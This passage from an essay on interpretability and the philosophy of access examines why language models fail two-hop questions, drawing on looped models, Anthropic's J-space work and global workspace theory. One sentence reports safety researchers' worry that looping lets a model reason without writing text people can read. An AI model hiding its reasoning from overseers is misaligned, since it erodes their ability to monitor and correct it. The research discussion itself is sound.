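The link between looping and Astra's success with long unwritten chains is therefore a hypothesis. It is reasonable because looping removes an obstacle that Zhang and colleagues found in standard models. But Astra may also be larger, deeper or better trained than its predecessors, and any of these could help. Looping also does not guarantee composition, as the ordinary looped model in Fu and colleagues' experiment shows.

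OpenAI could settle whether looping is the main reason for Astra's advantage over earlier models by training two versions of a model on the same data, one looped and one not. Outsiders can test a weaker prediction. If looping is the main reason, the advantage should be greatest when texts rarely combine the second fact with others, because standard models are least likely to have a usable copy of such a fact in their later layers. A general improvement in recall would not produce the same pattern.

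The safety researchers Kahn interviewed worried instead that looping lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing text that people can read. Several feared that other companies would take looping further.

### Partition, capacity limit or missing route?

Suppose that a model does not identify Hay until layer 5, but only layers 1 to 4 can look up where Hay was born. The lookup fails because those layers have already run by the time the name is available. A shorter prompt would not help. Within one forward pass, this looks like a partition between two processes, each with information that the other cannot use.

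But the lower layers hold both facts. They can look up Russ's spouse, and they can look up Hay's birthplace when the question names Hay. Unlike the two clerks in the earlier example, they resemble a single clerk who keeps both registers but may consult them only once before handing the result to a colleague, who copies it onto the reply form. Training the upper layers on the unfamiliar facts lets them look up the birthplace themselves. Looping instead returns the intermediate result to the lower layers, but in Fu and colleagues' ordinary looped model it comes back in a form that those layers cannot use.

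None of these remedies connects two stores that had been cut off from each other. Zhang and colleagues' standard model is a fairly clear case of a missing route, because the same eight layers handled the second step well whenever the second fact was familiar. Fu and colleagues' looped model is an even clearer case. It could find the bridge entity and look up the second fact, and lacked only a reliable way to get from its own representation of the name to the one the lookup required.

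The question is still open for the large models that Biran and colleagues studied. One could test it with questions whose bridge entities become readable at the same layer, varying how often the training text uses the second fact as a later step. If accuracy still depended on the fact when the timing was the same, the models would lack routes for some facts. If it depended mainly on the timing, a shortage of layers would be the better explanation. GPT-4o's success with countries and failure with years would fit the first result, but Yang and colleagues did not measure when the bridge entity became readable.

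The two explanations can also both be true. Whether a model identifies the bridge entity too late depends on which layer is the last that can look up the second fact. A model with a usable copy of that fact near the top of the network can identify the bridge entity quite late and still answer. If the only usable copy is near the bottom, the model may be too late even when it identifies the bridge entity early, and adding layers at the top will not help unless training also stores the fact in them.

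## Does a language model have a single access system?

Calling a failure a capacity limit assumes that one system has both pieces of information available and lacks only the means to use them together. Sperling's subjects fit this assumption, but a language model might not. Information might become available at a common point inside the network, or the network might consist of many circuits that each use particular facts in their own way. It is also unclear whether the system is one run of the network, a whole conversation, or the model together with what it writes before it answers.

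### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, an influential theory in neuroscience that Bernard Baars put forward in 1988, describes what a single access system would be. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe and reason about, with the unnoticed work of the circuits that adjust posture. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete to enter it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe entry as sudden. A stimulus either sets off sustained activity across much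 of the brain or causes only a brief local response. Not all researchers accept the theory.

### A shared store in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude models. They began with verbal report. For each layer, they calculated how slight changes to the model's internal state would alter the words it was likely to produce, at that token or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of numbers that generally disposes the model to say it. They averaged because a state can push the model towards a word in one text without making that word generally available for report. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. The J-space is their name for the set of states that can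 be formed by combining a few of these patterns.

The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on what the model says, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently picked soccer, the researchers swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby.

The effect on reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the sentence never names. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

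Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's internal state. They built representations of concepts by other methods, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the report test and 10% to 15% in the two-hop test.

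| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the model's top five words | Two-hop question: answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The model therefore uses the same contents for both report and reasoning, as Block's definition of access requires. It also uses them for many kinds of reasoning. In questions about France, the same swap from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space.

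Other processing bypasses the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no character count appeared in the J-space. When asked for the count, it answered correctly, and the number then appeared in the J-space. Unlike Stich's grammatical rule, which can never leave the process that uses it, the count became accessible when a question required it.

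### How much the store holds

About 25 of the word patterns are typically active at once, but many are related, so they represent fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including animals it had not yet reached, so the model was apparently representing the category rather than the individual animals it had read.

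Each layer has room for only one or two ideas, and there are signs that ideas compete for that room. The model could hold two concepts at the same token, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a sign of limited capacity, though they note that the loss in performance was moderate and that the limits may differ from those in people.

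This limit is still an unlikely reason for failing a two-hop question, which requires only one unstated intermediate name. The number of layers is a more plausible reason. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-space readout first, and 42 reached it in a later layer. The J-space has useful contents only from a little over a third of the way up the network until shortly before the output, so a long chain of steps could run out of layers while each layer still had plenty of room.

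A word that drops out of the J-space also remains available, because later tokens can still attend to the states the model computed when it read the word. Position effects show that models do not use all past tokens equally well, although Dehaene and Naccache write that all of them are equally and jointly available to attention.

### One store or many separate routes?

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, doubt that these results establish a single system. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, they accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with. But they say these might not form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects everything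 else. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on each other.

If a language model has no single access system, two contents could each be available for report and for some reasoning, but there might be no process that takes both as inputs. A failure to combine them would then look more like a missing connection, or even a partition, than a capacity limit.

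There is some evidence for a stream. New topics push old ones out of the J-space, and earlier contents shape later ones, as in the arithmetic example. Certain attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported an implanted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

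Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive. The heads might carry only some of the contents, or carry them imperfectly. The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the store may hold more than the lens shows. The method also selects patterns that influence the model's output, so one would expect them to have wide effects even if they had little else in common. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space.

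An independent replication gave mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal mechanisms of language models at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the tests with two junior colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. Swaps weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction. But on two-hop questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the bridge entity, so the test did not show that the model was using the bridge. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The representations of France and Paris may be so closely related that a model can get from a clue about France to Paris without taking two steps. The arithmetic test failed, perhaps because of a mistake in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda is still convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he takes no position on whether it amounts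 to a global workspace.

He also gives a reason why some facts might bypass a common store. If many circuits produce a concept and many others read it, it is efficient for them all to represent it the same way. But if a circuit reads a concept only when one particular other circuit produces it, the two can use a form of their own. A model could then combine some facts through the common store and others through dedicated connections, and be unable to combine a third group. This would fit the uneven results on two-hop questions, where a model succeeds with countries but not with years.

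Two contents can also be in the J-space together without being access-unified. The lens lists concepts but does not show how the model relates them. Bayne and Chalmers describe a similar problem in vision: a person who sees a red square and a blue circle must be able to report those, not a red circle and a blue square. A readout containing "Russ", "Hay", "Lee" and "spouse" would not show who was married to whom.

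The two-hop tests on Claude mostly involved questions it could already answer, so they suggest that a common store takes part when Claude succeeds but do not explain its failures. One could apply the lens to the question about Euler's age at death and the faces of a cube. If 82 appeared in the J-space and the model still did not answer "lead", the sum would have become available and the next step would have failed. If 82 never appeared, the problem probably arose earlier, although the lens might have missed it.

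Claude has no hemispheres, but Dehaene and Naccache suggest that researchers could bring the comparison with split-brain patients closer by dividing a model into parts and testing whether it develops two J-spaces whose contents sometimes conflict. Nothing in Anthropic's results suggests that Claude has two J-spaces now.

### A pass, a conversation or a model with notes

Even if a language model has one common store, we still need to determine what has access to its contents. Butlin and colleagues mention two possible subjects when discussing whether language models might have experiences. Each forward pass might be conscious separately, or experiences might be integrated across tokens, so that each running instance of the model has a single stream. The same two candidates arise for access, which concerns only what a system can do.

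It is odd to say that a single forward pass has access to a fact. A pass produces one token, so it cannot by itself report a fact that takes several words to state, and we cannot ask it a second question. When we say that a model can use the fact about Russ's marriage on its own, our evidence comes from a pass with a different prompt. It makes more sense to treat the pass as a period of time and ask what the model can do within it. A content can then be poised for report during one pass even if the report takes twenty passes to produce. The Jacobian lens suits this approach because it measures effects on later words as well as the next one.

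A conversation is a better candidate, since its passes are connected even when the model writes nothing relevant. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues implanted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message. The model did not mention lightning immediately, but it did when it said what thought had been implanted.

Separate conversations have no such connection. Suppose one user tells a model that Russ is married to Hay, and another user tells the same model, in a different conversation, that Hay was born in Showing. Neither conversation contains both facts, so the model cannot answer the two-hop question in either. It is more natural to count two systems here, each lacking one of the facts, than a single system made up of the model across all its conversations. That single system would be severely disunified, since no amount of computation could combine the two facts.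 Prompt facts are thus accessible to a particular conversation, while stored facts are available to every conversation with the same model.

The common store does not seem to depend on a single character using it, which is a reason not to attribute access instead to the Assistant, the character that a chatbot is trained to play. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model that had not yet had this training, and the J-space's contents did not consistently reflect any one character's point of view.

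The verdict on Russ and Hay depends on the choice of system and period. The next table covers the case where the model learned both facts in training, as in Balesni and colleagues' experiment.

| What we count | What the model can draw on | Are the two facts jointly accessible? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, straight after the two-hop question | Its weights and the question | Apparently not, since it answers at chance |
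| A conversation in which it has already answered both separate questions | Also its earlier answers | Probably, since it can read both facts in the text |
| A reply in which it writes out its steps | Also the name "Hay", once it has written it | Yes, for most such questions |

The weights are the same in all three cases. In the second, the user has done part of the work by asking for the facts separately. In the third, the model produces the missing name itself, and this is the case people disagree about.

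### Whether written steps count

One reason to count written steps is that access concerns what a system could do. A model that can write "Hay" whenever it needs to, and then give the birthplace, can use both facts to answer the question. People also reason in stages. Someone working out 17 × 24 in their head may find 17 × 20 and then add 17 × 4, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked access to one of the numbers. A written step also adds no outside information, because everything the model writes about Russ comes from its own weights.

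Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model uses its workspace. On this view, the workspace can support any number of steps in a row, but its contents must regularly pass through the narrow channel of a single written token. In an experiment that fits this suggestion, they removed the most active J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5. The model lost much less accuracy on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

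But the same result also supports the other side. If the page does a job that the internal store would otherwise do, joint access may exist only once the note is written. When the two clerks exchange a slip of paper, the office can answer a question that neither clerk could, but we do not conclude that either clerk had access to both registers all along. Researchers likewise treat cross-cueing in split-brain patients as a way around the division, not as evidence against it.

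The comparison with the clerks is imperfect because every pass of a model uses the same weights. A written step is more like a note to oneself, but such a note can still give its writer access they did not have before. A person who cannot keep two long telephone numbers in mind can write them down and compare them digit by digit, but we would not say that they could hold both in mind beforehand.

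Bayne and Chalmers set aside the unity of consciousness across time, so their definition, applied to a model, requires a moment when both facts are available together. There seems to be no such moment before the model writes "Hay". Afterwards there is, because the text now identifies Russ's spouse and the name gives the model a cue for the birthplace. The written step creates joint access rather than revealing access that already existed.

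Someone who thinks written steps should count could reply that a content is available if the system can easily use it, and that writing one word is easy. Access unity would then depend on how much effort we allow, as it does for people with half-forgotten facts. But a person who recalls such a fact and silently combines it with another needs only time, whereas the model also needs to write down a result and read it back.

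We can tell these needs apart with filler tokens, which allow more computation without a written result. Where filler turned Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers into right ones, the model did not need to read anything back. If a model still failed on Russ and Hay with any amount of filler, but succeeded as soon as it had written "Hay", that would show it needed the written name and not only more computation.
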